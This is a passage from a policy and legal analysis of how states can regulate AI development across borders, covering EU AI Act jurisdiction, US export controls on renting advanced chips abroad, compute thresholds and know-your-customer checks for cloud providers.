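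Whether the same approach would work for compute depends on who runs the world's data centres. In Richardson and colleagues' dataset of projects outside the United States, American companies operated 18% of projects and accounted for 48% of investment. Among projects that reportedly involve AI, those shares were 27% and 56%. Chinese companies operated 8% of all projects and accounted for 5% of investment, which the researchers consider an underestimate because data on China are poor. In 26 countries, American companies operated projects with a recorded value and Chinese companies did not; the reverse was true in eight.

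The largest uncertainty is that 36% of the investment had no identifiable operator. The American share would be 48% if none of those operators were American and 84% if all of them were. The sample may also overrepresent government-backed projects relative to commercial ones, because the researchers asked an AI search tool about "sovereign compute projects" in each of 193 countries and then checked the results by hand. They stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the recent building, and some of the $360 billion they counted was for projects that existed only as plans.

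If 54% of the world's compute is in the United States and American companies run 48% of the rest, the American government could claim authority over about 76% of the total, based on either where the compute is or who runs it. This estimate is rough because it combines a measure of capacity with a measure of investment. But King's figures, which come from a quite different method that started from chip sales, put American cloud providers' share at a similar level, 80%.

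Hardly any other state could do this. Operators from outside the United States and China that worked abroad accounted for 12% of the projects but a negligible share of the investment. If Britain or Japan already regulated the data centres on its territory, a rule for its national operators would add almost nothing.

Customers can avoid an operator rule by changing operators. A developer can rent from a local company, as Moonshot reportedly tried to do with small European providers, or run its own chips. Host countries also have a reason to encourage local operators. Bleu, a French operator owned by Orange and Capgemini, sells Microsoft's cloud services, largely unchanged, from data centres in France, and one of its selling points is protection from foreign law. An operator rule helps with copied weights only while they run on a regulated operator's machines, and running them on a single office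 server is enough to avoid it.

### The market served

The European Union has few leading developers and no cloud provider on the scale of Amazon or Microsoft, but it has hundreds of millions of well-off customers, and its AI Act relies on them. Article 2 applies the law to providers, wherever they are based, who put an AI system into service in the Union or place a system or general-purpose model on the market there. (A general-purpose model, such as GPT or Claude, can do many different tasks, while a system is a product such as a chatbot or a tool for scoring loan applicants.) The law also covers providers and users in other countries if their system's output is used in the Union.

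The output rule is meant to stop companies from avoiding the EU AI Act by outsourcing. Suppose a Spanish bank sends its customers' data to a firm in Morocco, whose AI system scores the customers for loans and sends back the scores. The system has never been on the European market. *Recital 22*, part of the Act's preamble, which guides interpretation, describes a similar arrangement and gives the prevention of circumvention as a reason for covering it. The recital refers to output "intended to be used in the Union", while the article requires only that the output is used there. A Moroccan firm that did not know its scores would be used in Spain might cite this difference to argue that the Act does not apply to it.

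Relocating in any of the four ways does not by itself exempt a developer from a market rule. The developer can rent chips in Malaysia, ship its own chips there, run the weights from a server in Brazil and register in Bermuda, and the law still applies if the developer offers the model to Europeans.

Yew and colleagues looked for ways a firm could keep its European revenue and still avoid the law. In one, the Moroccan firm would have an employee read the AI's score and send the bank only the employee's own decision. The firm could then argue that the bank had used a human judgement and no AI output. A simple rule-based program could replace the employee. The researchers acknowledge that these are mostly hypotheses, because little avoidance of the Act had been documented when they wrote in 2025. They cite estimates that compliance can cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models, which gives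 a small firm with one product a real incentive to avoid the Act but is trivial for a developer that spends billions.

For the largest developers, withdrawal matters more. Lancieri and colleagues note that Apple and Meta withheld AI models from Europe and blamed unpredictable regulation. A developer that stays out of the market has no obligations under a market rule, but its model might still harm Europeans, for instance by helping someone elsewhere attack their computer networks.

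The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), an American law firm, the Commission can request documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. These powers are meant to escalate, starting with requests for information, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market, and providers from outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it to whom officials can send documents, as The Next Web reported.

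The Moroccan firm has longer to wait. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### Models that never reach the market

A developer can also avoid a market rule by keeping its best model to itself. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, according to *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025). A company could never release a model, use it internally to write code and design better models, and sell only weaker ones. Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, calls it an open question whether the EU AI Act covers internal use at all. SB 53, by contrast, expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risk from using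 their models internally.

A California developer might train a model and use it only in its California offices. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and Apollo Research reads this as covering both the main training and later refinements. That exclusion may end once the developer starts using the model for its ordinary work, but the Act still applies only if something connects the model with the Union. The developer has not sold the model there. The Act covers an AI system that a company puts into service for its own use only if that use is in the Union. The rule on output also mentions only systems, not models, and the output stays in California.

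The case for applying the EU AI Act becomes much stronger if the developer's Dublin office starts using the model. A recital exempts models used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but it keeps models with systemic risk, the most capable category, under the law in every case. The European Commission's question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also rules out the exemption for such models. The developer might try the separate exemption for AI that serves only scientific research and development, which Yew and colleagues point out does not clearly exclude commercial research.

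The gap is narrower for a model that the developer eventually sells in Europe. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess risks over a model's whole life, including development before release. Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice must also describe how they have used a model and whether they plan to use other AI models to develop it further. The Commission may therefore learn about a secret model from the paperwork for its successor. But it would learn late, and would have no clear power over a model that stayed in California. Only a rule that attaches to the developer, the operator or the data centre covers that model while the company is using it.

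### When the rule applies but the fine fails

When a state regulates effects on its residents but has no leverage over the company, its fines can go uncollected, as European fines against Clearview have, including a Dutch one from September 2024. A market rule for AI models should be easier to enforce against a company that wants European customers, because the company could lose the sales that bring it under the law.

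OpenAI does have European customers, and a fine against it failed for a different reason. Italy's data protection authority fined the company €15 million in December 2024 over ChatGPT. *Top 10 enforcement patterns in AI regulation* (Sun, 2026) reports that the fine was annulled on appeal in March 2026 on jurisdictional grounds, without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law.

The likely background is a rule that a company with its main establishment in one EU state is supervised mainly by that state's data regulator. OpenAI made its Irish company responsible for European users' data in February 2024, after the Italian investigation had begun and before the fine. If that is why the fine was overturned, an ordinary corporate decision changed which regulator could punish OpenAI, even though the company never left the EU and may not have been trying to avoid the Italian regulator. Clearview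 has no establishment in the EU, so any national authority there may fine it. The result is a little perverse, because the authorities with clear power over Clearview cannot collect their fines, while the Italian authority lost its case against OpenAI, which could pay.

The AI Act avoids this problem for general-purpose models because only the Commission supervises them. The July 2026 amendments also gave the Commission's AI Office sole charge of most AI systems built on such a model when the same corporate group makes both. Before that, the model and the system had to come from the same provider, so a group could have changed its supervisor by putting them in separate subsidiaries.

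A company can also operate in a regulator's market but fall outside its jurisdiction because the rules don't cover that type of service. People used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexual deepfakes in January 2026. Sun reports that Ofcom then concluded that xAI was outside its jurisdiction because Grok did not count as a service on which users share content with one another. No other connecting factor would have helped, since the problem was the definition of the service.

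### Using more than one factor

A state can use more than one connecting factor. Article 2 lists alternatives and covers a company that meets any of them. An American statute could likewise cover a training run if the run takes place in the United States, if an American company operates the data centre, or if the developer or its ultimate parent (the company at the top of the chain of ownership) has its headquarters in the United States. To escape the statute, a developer would have to change all of these facts, which would take as long as the slowest change.

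Rules that reach beyond a state's borders overlap more with other states' rules, and Lancieri and colleagues argue that this is why most laws still stop at the border. Companies that face several extraterritorial rules must find out what each one requires, and may have to build separate versions of a product or leave some markets. Sometimes companies adopt the strictest rule everywhere, as Apple did when it put the EU's standard charging port on iPhones worldwide. Lancieri and colleagues doubt that this will happen with AI, because governments see AI as a matter of national power, and they expect fragmented rules with occasional cooperation. Their game contains no estimates of how often companies evade rules or how much evasion costs them, so it is better for setting out a government's options than for predicting the result.

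The United States can attach a rule to all four factors. The EU has to rely mainly on its market, and a small state with few data centres or customers has little to attach a rule to unless it acts with other states.

| Connecting factor | Developer rents chips abroad | Developer moves its chips | Developer copies weights abroad | Developer re-registers | What enforcement needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
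| Place of the data centre | Fails | Fails | Fails | Holds | Inspectors with access to the site |
| Developer's headquarters | Holds | Holds | Holds for the developer's own copy | Fails, unless the rule looks past the register | Managers or assets in the home state |
| Operator's nationality | Holds if the operator is from the regulating state | Holds if such an operator runs the new site | Holds only on such an operator's machines | Holds | Operators that know their customers |
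| Market served | Holds while the developer sells there | Holds while the developer sells there | Holds if somebody offers the model there | Holds while the developer sells there | Local revenue, or power to block sales |

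## Export rules that follow the chips abroad

The United States can also regulate a data centre abroad through the chips inside it. Suppose Nvidia designs a chip in California, a Taiwanese foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs) manufactures it, a Malaysian company installs it in a data centre in Johor, and ByteDance, in Beijing, rents it. American law can require a licence at several points in this chain because the chip comes from American technology, even though neither the data centre's operator nor its customer is American.

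### How a chip stays under American law

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations. Under these regulations, an export sends a chip out of the United States. A re-export sends it from one foreign country to another, as when a distributor in Singapore ships servers on to Malaysia. An in-country transfer changes the chip's user or use within one foreign country, even if the chip doesn't move. Any of these can require a licence, whether or not the person responsible is American.

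Although the chip in the example was never in the United States, it comes under the regulations through the foreign direct product rule, which covers certain goods made abroad. A chip qualifies if it, or the major equipment in the factory that made it, is the direct product of specified American technology or software. The leading foundries depend on American equipment and design software, so the rule covers practically every advanced AI chip made outside China.

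The bureau has written several versions of this rule for different goods and buyers. In October 2023, for example, it listed 13 entities, made up of two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries. Foundries then needed an American licence to send chips to any of them, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. The version for advanced computing chips now covers shipments to every country.

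A foreign product is normally exempt if American content makes up no more than 25% of its value, or 10% for some destinations. Lawyers call this the *de minimis* exemption. Under the rule the bureau published in November 2026, nobody can use the exemption for chips they know will serve a restricted customer. Morrison Foerster calls this a "see-through" provision, because an American chip stays under control even inside a foreign server. AI chips make up so much of a server's price that the exemption probably helped few sellers anyway.

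These rules don't give American inspectors a right to enter the building in Johor. The bureau's power over the operator comes mostly from controlling its future supply. The bureau can refuse licences or put the company on the Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a licence to receive American goods. It has much less power over an operator that never needs another American chip, though that operator's equipment will fall behind within a few years.

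### From who buys the chips to who uses them

The first American controls on AI chips, in October 2022, depended mainly on where the chips were going. A Chinese company could avoid them by buying through a subsidiary in another country. The bureau responded with a headquarters test. Since November 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world to a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The embargoed countries, listed in the regulations as Country Group D:5, include China, Russia, Iran and Cuba. A supplier therefore needs a licence to sell these chips to Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore.

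Alibaba could still rent the chips from someone else. The bureau had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration tried to limit the renting of advanced chips with the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for such chips worldwide, with easier terms for close allies. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes the rule's aim as preserving American technological leadership while keeping large clusters of chips and the most advanced models from people who might use them for weapons, cyberattacks or human rights abuses.

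The Diffusion Rule restricted the renting of chips through promises from recipients. In certain transactions, the final recipient had to certify that it would not transfer the chips outside a group of allied countries such as Germany and Japan, or rent out access to them there. According to a summary on JD Supra, large buyers had to send this certificate to the bureau before the first shipment. "Large" meant more than 253 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the American measure of a chip's computing power, which can be added up over a shipment or a data centre. That is about 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

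Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. But the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, which left companies unsure whether the headquarters test was still in force. In May 2026 the bureau confirmed in guidance that it was. The test was older than the Diffusion Rule, so the promise not to enforce that rule did not affect it, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains.

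The same guidance allowed "bona fide operators" of data centres to keep using the chips they already had until further notice. Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out that the bureau had not defined the term or given a timeline. The bureau also referred companies to the procedure for reporting their own violations, which Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* interpreted as a possible sign of stricter enforcement.

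Meanwhile, the administration had made it easier to sell some chips to China directly. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 TPP and a set memory speed, such as Nvidia's H200, if exporters met certain conditions. More powerful chips still faced a presumption of denial in most circumstances, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026).

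A separate rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's affiliates rule of September 2025, would extend the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed parties, so that a listed company could not buy through an unlisted subsidiary. In November 2025 the bureau suspended the rule until 9 November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. The suspension matters less for advanced AI chips, because the headquarters test already covers a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries.

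### The rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026 the bureau published an interim final rule on remote access, which took effect immediately and is open for public comment until 19 January 2027. In line with an executive order, the rule uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence". An "advanced SI semiconductor" is therefore an ordinary advanced AI chip, and the term does not imply superhuman systems.

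The central provision is an end-use control, a licence requirement that depends on what the buyer will do with the goods. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that will provide a significant volume of compute, directly or indirectly, to a company that fails the headquarters test. In American export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a supplier can't avoid the requirement by not asking. "Indirectly" covers a Chinese customer that rents through a reseller.

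The licence requirement applies to moving the chips, not to renting them out. Operators could get around it by importing chips for a Japanese customer and later renting them to ByteDance, so the rule treats such a change of use as a transfer. The owner or operator then needs a licence, even if it took no part in the original purchase.

A significant volume means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, at one data centre or across "linked" data centres. Morrison Foerster describe linked data centres as networked facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore cannot stay below the threshold just by splitting one cluster between two buildings.

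Data centres that already provided this much compute to restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one, they face future export restrictions. The bureau will consider applications under the end-use control case by case, which is formally more lenient than the presumption of denial for selling the best chips to a Chinese company. How much renting the rule prevents will therefore depend on how many licences the bureau grants.

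The bureau exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show users of online shops and social media, because it considers them less of a security threat. But the same chips can run a recommender system or train a language model. ByteDance does both, so the operator will need a way to tell which one ByteDance is doing.

A second provision now requires suppliers to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Hwang (2026), in *美 정부, 中 기업의 해외 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단 추진*, had listed seven countries a few days earlier, including Norway and South Africa. The commerce secretary can still add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

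American companies and their subsidiaries don't need the new licence for the five countries, as long as the supplier files reports, which Stan (2026) describes as monthly in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. An American cloud provider can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one, although the end-use control still applies if the American provider rents to Chinese companies there.

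The bureau also warned governments that it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion". It may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the American export control system, and may put the foreign companies involved on the Entity List.

### What 12 million TPP amounts to

Under the regulations, a chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. If the chip can work at several lengths, the highest result counts. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Both give a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold of 12,000,000 corresponds to about 760 H100s.

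Training runs use only part of a chip's peak speed, because chips spend time waiting for data. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, 760 H100s do about 3 × 10^17 operations per second. They would need 386 days for a run of 10^25 operations, the level above which the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and more than ten years for a run of 10^26 operations, the level that brings a developer under California's SB 53.

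With newer chips, the threshold corresponds to far fewer of them:

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips at the threshold | Days for 10^25 operations (16-bit, 40% utilisation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 760 | 386 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 386 |
| B300 | 60,000 | 200 | 579 |

An operator reaches the threshold with 25 servers that each hold eight B300s. The limit is stricter for the B300 because the chip's exceptional speed on 4-bit numbers raises its TPP, even though most training uses longer numbers. Training partly at 8-bit precision, as some developers do, shortens the times in the table, and training fully at 8-bit precision roughly halves them.

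The threshold limits the rate of computing, not the total. A Chinese developer may use 700 H100s in one data centre for as long as it likes without bringing the operator under the end-use control. With those chips it could fine-tune models, run experiments or serve a modest number of customers, but it could not train a leading model in a reasonable time. The bureau seems to have intended roughly this result.

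### What the rule covers and what it misses

The large deals reported before November are well over the threshold. Tencent's 15,000 B200s from a Japanese cloud provider have a combined TPP of about 540 million, 45 times the limit. The roughly 2,400 chips that the four engineers from Beijing rented in Malaysia would have about three times the limit if they were H100s. A customer cannot avoid the end-use control by moving from Malaysia to Spain, because it applies in every foreign country.

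A developer might avoid the licence requirement by splitting the work between unrelated operators. Suppose a Chinese developer rents 700 H100s from each of ten companies and trains one model on all of them, using a method like DiLoCo that needs little communication between sites. Each data centre would be at 11 million TPP, just below the threshold. Together, they could do 10^25 operations in about six weeks if splitting the work didn't slow the training. The bureau could argue that the developer's software had linked the data centres, but the licence requirement depends on what a supplier or operator knows, and each operator might know only about its own contract.

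The licence requirement depends on where a company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, not on the founders' nationality. A Chinese developer that moved its parent company and most of its staff to Singapore, as Manus did, might therefore no longer count as headquartered in China. The bureau still expects suppliers and data centres to examine direct and indirect ownership, and Crowell & Moring advise exporters to trace the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own the company.

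The rule also does not appear to cover data centres in the United States, even if Chinese companies rent from them. It applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, and moving a chip from an American warehouse to a data centre in Virginia is none of these. American officials can at least inspect that data centre. The House has passed a bill by Representative Michael Lawler that would extend export controls to remote access itself, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

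The end-use control does not apply to developers from outside the listed countries either. A British company could train a dangerous model on 100,000 American chips in Malaysia, and the only new obstacle would be a licence to ship the chips there. An American company would not need the licence. The rule also removed the Diffusion Rule's control on exporting model weights, so it does little about a model after it is trained.

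### Was renting already illegal?

The bureau's statements about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese customers remotely may matter as much as the new requirements. Morrison Foerster call these statements "significant but contestable". If the bureau is right, some operators may have broken the law before November, and the 90 days would not necessarily protect them from penalties.

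The operators can point to the advice of 2009 and 2014, and Wiley concludes that before this rule, American export controls did not prevent data centres from providing remote access. The bureau's best reply is probably that its advice covered selling computing time, not shipping chips. The headquarters test covers chips sent "for" a Chinese company, and a supplier that ships thousands of chips to a data centre built for ByteDance is arguably sending them for ByteDance. This argument is fairly persuasive for a data centre with one Chinese tenant under a long contract, but much weaker for an ordinary cloud provider that had some spare servers.

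The dispute is also relevant to the accusation against Moonshot. If the chips went to Thailand for Moonshot's use, the supplier may have needed a licence from the start, even if renting them was lawful.

### Whether the bureau can enforce it

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, suggests how slow enforcement can be. American officials suspect it of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. According to the government's account, reported by ABC News, the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, while American agents and Singapore police checked its sites. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation, which was still open in November 2026.

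That month the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have held back to avoid damaging relations with China. If so, the delay was a policy choice that more investigators would not have prevented.

The drafting of the November rule points to the same tension. The bureau announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a bureau rule written by anyone else. An agency may be less keen to enforce a rule it did not write, though that is speculation this early.

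One advantage of the rule is that suppliers and operators must check their customers and apply for a licence before they act, so the bureau does not have to find every large rental itself. The Megaspeed case offers some support for this approach, because Nvidia cut Megaspeed off within about a month of the request for records. But Nvidia was also under pressure from a federal investigation. A small operator in a country with little American presence may feel less pressure, and its ability to check its customers is a separate problem.

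### Chips from elsewhere

If American chips come with conditions, Chinese developers have more reason to use Chinese chips, and foreign data centres may eventually use them too. The foreign direct product rule might legally cover some of those chips, because Chinese factories also own American equipment, but the bureau has little power to enforce it against a Chinese factory selling to a Chinese company.

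Chinese companies would struggle to replace the rented chips in the short run. ChinaTalk roughly estimates that ending all remote access would take away more than a third of their compute. To replace it, domestic chipmakers would have to supply more than they have in total so far. The actual loss will be smaller, because some rentals fall below the threshold or will receive a licence.

The November rule will also make it harder for Chinese companies to get one substitute, AI chips of their own design made in Taiwan. A foundry that makes an advanced chip for an outside designer must presume that it is a restricted AI chip unless the foundry can show otherwise. The rule leaves fewer ways to show this when the designer is in a country where exports of such chips need a licence.

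The objection is stronger over ten years. A rule based on the origin of chips works only while buyers have no good alternative, and every restriction gives them a reason to pay for one. It will take years to tell whether the November rule has sped this up, because American controls had already given Chinese chipmakers a protected market before 2026.

### A rule against rivals

A more basic limitation of the November rule as a model for AI oversight is that it imposes no safety requirements. A Chinese developer that tested its models thoroughly would face the same licence requirement as one that did no testing. In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP praised the rule for protecting "America's lead in the AI race" and keeping chips from "our foremost enemy". Governments asked to help enforce the rule could reasonably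 see it as industrial competition.

The bureau answers that the rule addresses dangerous uses. It lists weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and weaponised disinformation among the uses that advanced models might support. These overlap with the harms that worry safety regulators, but the rule treats the location of a developer's headquarters as a proxy for how the developer will use a model. That may be a sensible way to deny a rival military access to compute, but it is a poor guide to whether a model will cause an accident.

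### Licences with safety conditions

American export licences could also be used to impose safety duties, because they already come with conditions. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) notes that when the government authorised chips for certain Middle Eastern countries, it said the licences would carry "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The policy for selling chips such as the H200 to China also makes approval depend on customer checks. Adding safety duties would change a licence's conditions more than its legal form.

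The bureau could require a licence for any foreign data centre above a certain size, and grant it on condition that the operator rents large amounts of compute only to developers that test their models for dangerous capabilities and report serious incidents to a regulator. The operator would write these duties into its contracts. Renting to a developer that refused them would count as a change of use and require a new licence, and the bureau could stop the supply of new chips. A developer could not avoid these duties by moving to another country or re-registering its company, as long as it still wanted American chips.

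The threshold would have to be higher than 12 million TPP, or the bureau would be licensing many data centres that could never train a leading model. A developer needs about 460 million TPP, which is 29,000 H100s or 13,000 B200s, to finish a run of 10^26 operations in 100 days at 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision. At the Diffusion Rule's figure of 253 million, the same run would take about six months. A regulator that wanted to cover such runs might set the threshold near 253 million, and would need to count linked data centres together, as the November rule does.

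The bureau probably has the legal authority to impose some of these conditions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it restrict end uses that threaten American national security or foreign policy. A condition requiring tests of whether AI systems help with biological weapons fits that purpose well. A condition about protecting children from chatbots, or about fair decisions on loans, would be much harder to justify.

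The US government could not use export licences to supervise the leading American developers at home, because chips that stay in the United States do not need them. If Congress did not regulate those developers, safety conditions would apply only to data centres abroad, and foreign governments would have good reason to call the conditions protectionist.

Export rules can also be short-lived. The bureau can issue rules quickly under the 2018 act because it needs no notice or public comment, but it can drop them almost as quickly. The government abandoned the Diffusion Rule four months after issuing it and suspended the affiliates rule within six weeks of publication. Developers have little reason to plan around a safety condition that officials can trade away in tariff negotiations. Congress could make such conditions harder to abandon by writing them into a statute, and it could impose the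 same duties on American developers at home.

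## Checking who uses the compute and where the chips are

The US government can attach conditions to the chips in a Johor data centre, but its officials aren't on site. They depend on the operator to identify new customers and on someone to confirm that the chips are still in Johor. Regulators enforcing rules on developers need the same information, because they can't act on a foreign training run they don't know about.

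### What a cloud provider can see

Governments often get information about the people they want to regulate from intermediaries, firms that deal with those people directly and can check, report or refuse them. Airlines check passports, and banks check who is opening an account. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed using cloud providers in the same way. The providers would protect models from theft, keep records of who used how much compute, verify some facts about customers and their work, and cut off customers who broke the rules.

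A provider already has much of the information it would need for these checks from billing its customers: the name on the account, who pays, which chips the customer rents and for how long. It can also measure how much power the chips draw, how busy they are and how much data they exchange. Heim and colleagues think these measurements would probably let a provider tell a large training run from the everyday running of a finished model, without reading the customer's code or data.

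A provider can calculate the maximum size of a customer's training run from billing records alone. If a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 30 days, that is 7.2 million chip-hours, enough for at most about 2.6 × 10^25 operations at the chip's peak 16-bit speed. At a realistic 40% of peak speed, the total is about 10^25, the EU AI Act's threshold. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost $140 million at $2 an hour, an order the provider would be unlikely to overlook.

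It is harder to tell what the customer is doing with the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software trained on records such as those of an MIT computing cluster recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. However, nobody has systematically tested such software on customers who are trying to mislead it, and its accuracy falls when a developer spreads the training over several providers.

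A compute provider cannot tell what data a customer trained on, or whether the customer tested the model for dangerous capabilities, unless it gets access to the customer's code and data. So it could warn a regulator that a developer had used more than 10^26 operations, but not that the developer had skipped its safety tests. Heim and colleagues suggest that confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted even from the machine's owner, might eventually help. With more research, it might let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else.

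A provider sees only what happens on its own machines, so if a developer splits a run between two providers, only someone with both sets of records can add up the total compute. A company that owns its data centres has no outside provider. Heim and colleagues would treat the company's data centre business as a provider, so that the company couldn't avoid the duties by calling its use internal. This would close a legal gap, but a company such as Google would then be reporting on itself.

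### What American rules require

A know-your-customer rule requires an intermediary to establish who its customer is and who owns or controls that customer. The United States has been trying to impose one on cloud providers since January 2021, when President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make American providers verify their foreign customers because foreign hackers had been renting American servers. In October 2023, President Biden added a duty to report foreign customers who trained powerful AI models.

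The department proposed a rule in January 2024 that would have required providers, and foreign resellers of American cloud services, to collect each foreign customer's name, address, source of payment and internet addresses. They would also have had to identify the customer's beneficial owners, including anyone who held at least 25% of it. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. His own 2021 order remained, but the department does not appear to have made the rule final.

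Heim and colleagues wanted to go further and also check American customers who use as much compute as the largest models need. That makes sense for a safety regime, since an American developer can be as careless as a foreign one. But the 2024 proposal grew out of worries about foreign hackers and did not cover American customers.

The US government has imposed customer checks through export licences instead. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), an exporter that wants case-by-case review for H200-class chips going to China must meet several conditions about their eventual users:

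- It must send the bureau a description of the buyer's know-your-customer procedures, which have to keep military users and parties on the Entity List from using the chips remotely.
- It must list the intended remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose ultimate parent is based there.
- If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that the buyer won't pass on model weights trained on them to anyone the application doesn't name, unless the bureau agrees.

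An American laboratory must also test a sample from each shipment, but only to confirm how fast the chips are.

A Chinese cloud company would have to name nearly every customer it expected to serve, so the bureau could learn a great deal from the list, though it would go out of date as customers changed. The bureau's explanation refers to "rigorous" procedures for checking customers, but the regulation requires the exporter only to obtain a description of them and pass it on. The bureau expects about 100 extra applications a year, few enough for its staff to read every description, but they would have to test the procedure to find out whether a sales office in Shenzhen follows it.

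The ownership checks in the Bureau of Industry and Security's remote-access rule of November 2026 extend the duty to many more companies, including foreign foundries.

### How such checks have worked in finance

Firms that set up companies for clients have had a similar duty for years. The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, expects them to identify the real owner of each company they create. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether firms comply.

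For *Global Shell Games* (2014), the three researchers posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company confidentially, and sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 of these firms in 182 countries. They chose at random which firms received which version of the email, so they could attribute differences in the replies to the wording. In the baseline version, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. In others, the consultant worked in government procurement in a country known for corruption, or had a background that should have suggested terrorist financing. Some emails mentioned the international rules or the penalties for breaking them, and some offered extra money to avoid the paperwork.

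Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% did not ask for any identity documents. Firms were less likely to answer the consultant with the corrupt background, but those that did answer were no stricter with him. Telling firms about the rules did not make them more likely to comply. Offering to pay extra made firms much less likely to ask for certified documents.

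Firms in tax havens such as the Cayman Islands followed the rules considerably more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Other governments had spent years pressing the havens to supervise this business, while many American states did not require the firms to ask who owned a company. A regulator should therefore be wary of assuming that a cloud provider in Texas checks its customers better than one in Malaysia.

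The experiment probably overstates how easy it was to get an anonymous company. The researchers did not complete the purchases, and a firm that asked for no identification by email might have wanted a passport before taking payment. Many firms never replied, and some of them may have been turning down a client who seemed suspicious. Even so, a few refusals would matter little to a client who could email a dozen firms.

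The same researchers later approached thousands of banks for business accounts, again varying how risky the customer looked. In *Banking Bad?* they reported that signs of risk made little difference to the banks' responses. This result is more worrying for cloud regulation than that of the first experiment, because banks are much larger than company-formation firms and regulators supervise them far more closely.

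### Whether large cloud providers would do better

Amazon and Microsoft are likely to check their customers better than a two-person firm that sells shell companies by email. A shell company might cost a few thousand dollars, which won't pay for much investigation of the buyer. Tencent's contract for chips in Japan was worth $1.2 billion, and a provider can afford to send someone to visit a customer like that. Very few developers need compute on that scale, so a provider would have few such customers to check. Large providers also have assets that a regulator can seize.

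A large company can still monitor its customers poorly. In October 2024 TD Bank, one of the largest banks in North America, pleaded guilty to money-laundering offences and agreed to pay about $3 billion. The US Justice Department said the bank had left 92% of its transaction volume unmonitored for more than six years while trying to hold down costs. A compute provider with a billion-dollar contract can afford to investigate the customer, but it also has a strong reason to avoid finding problems, because it could lose the contract.

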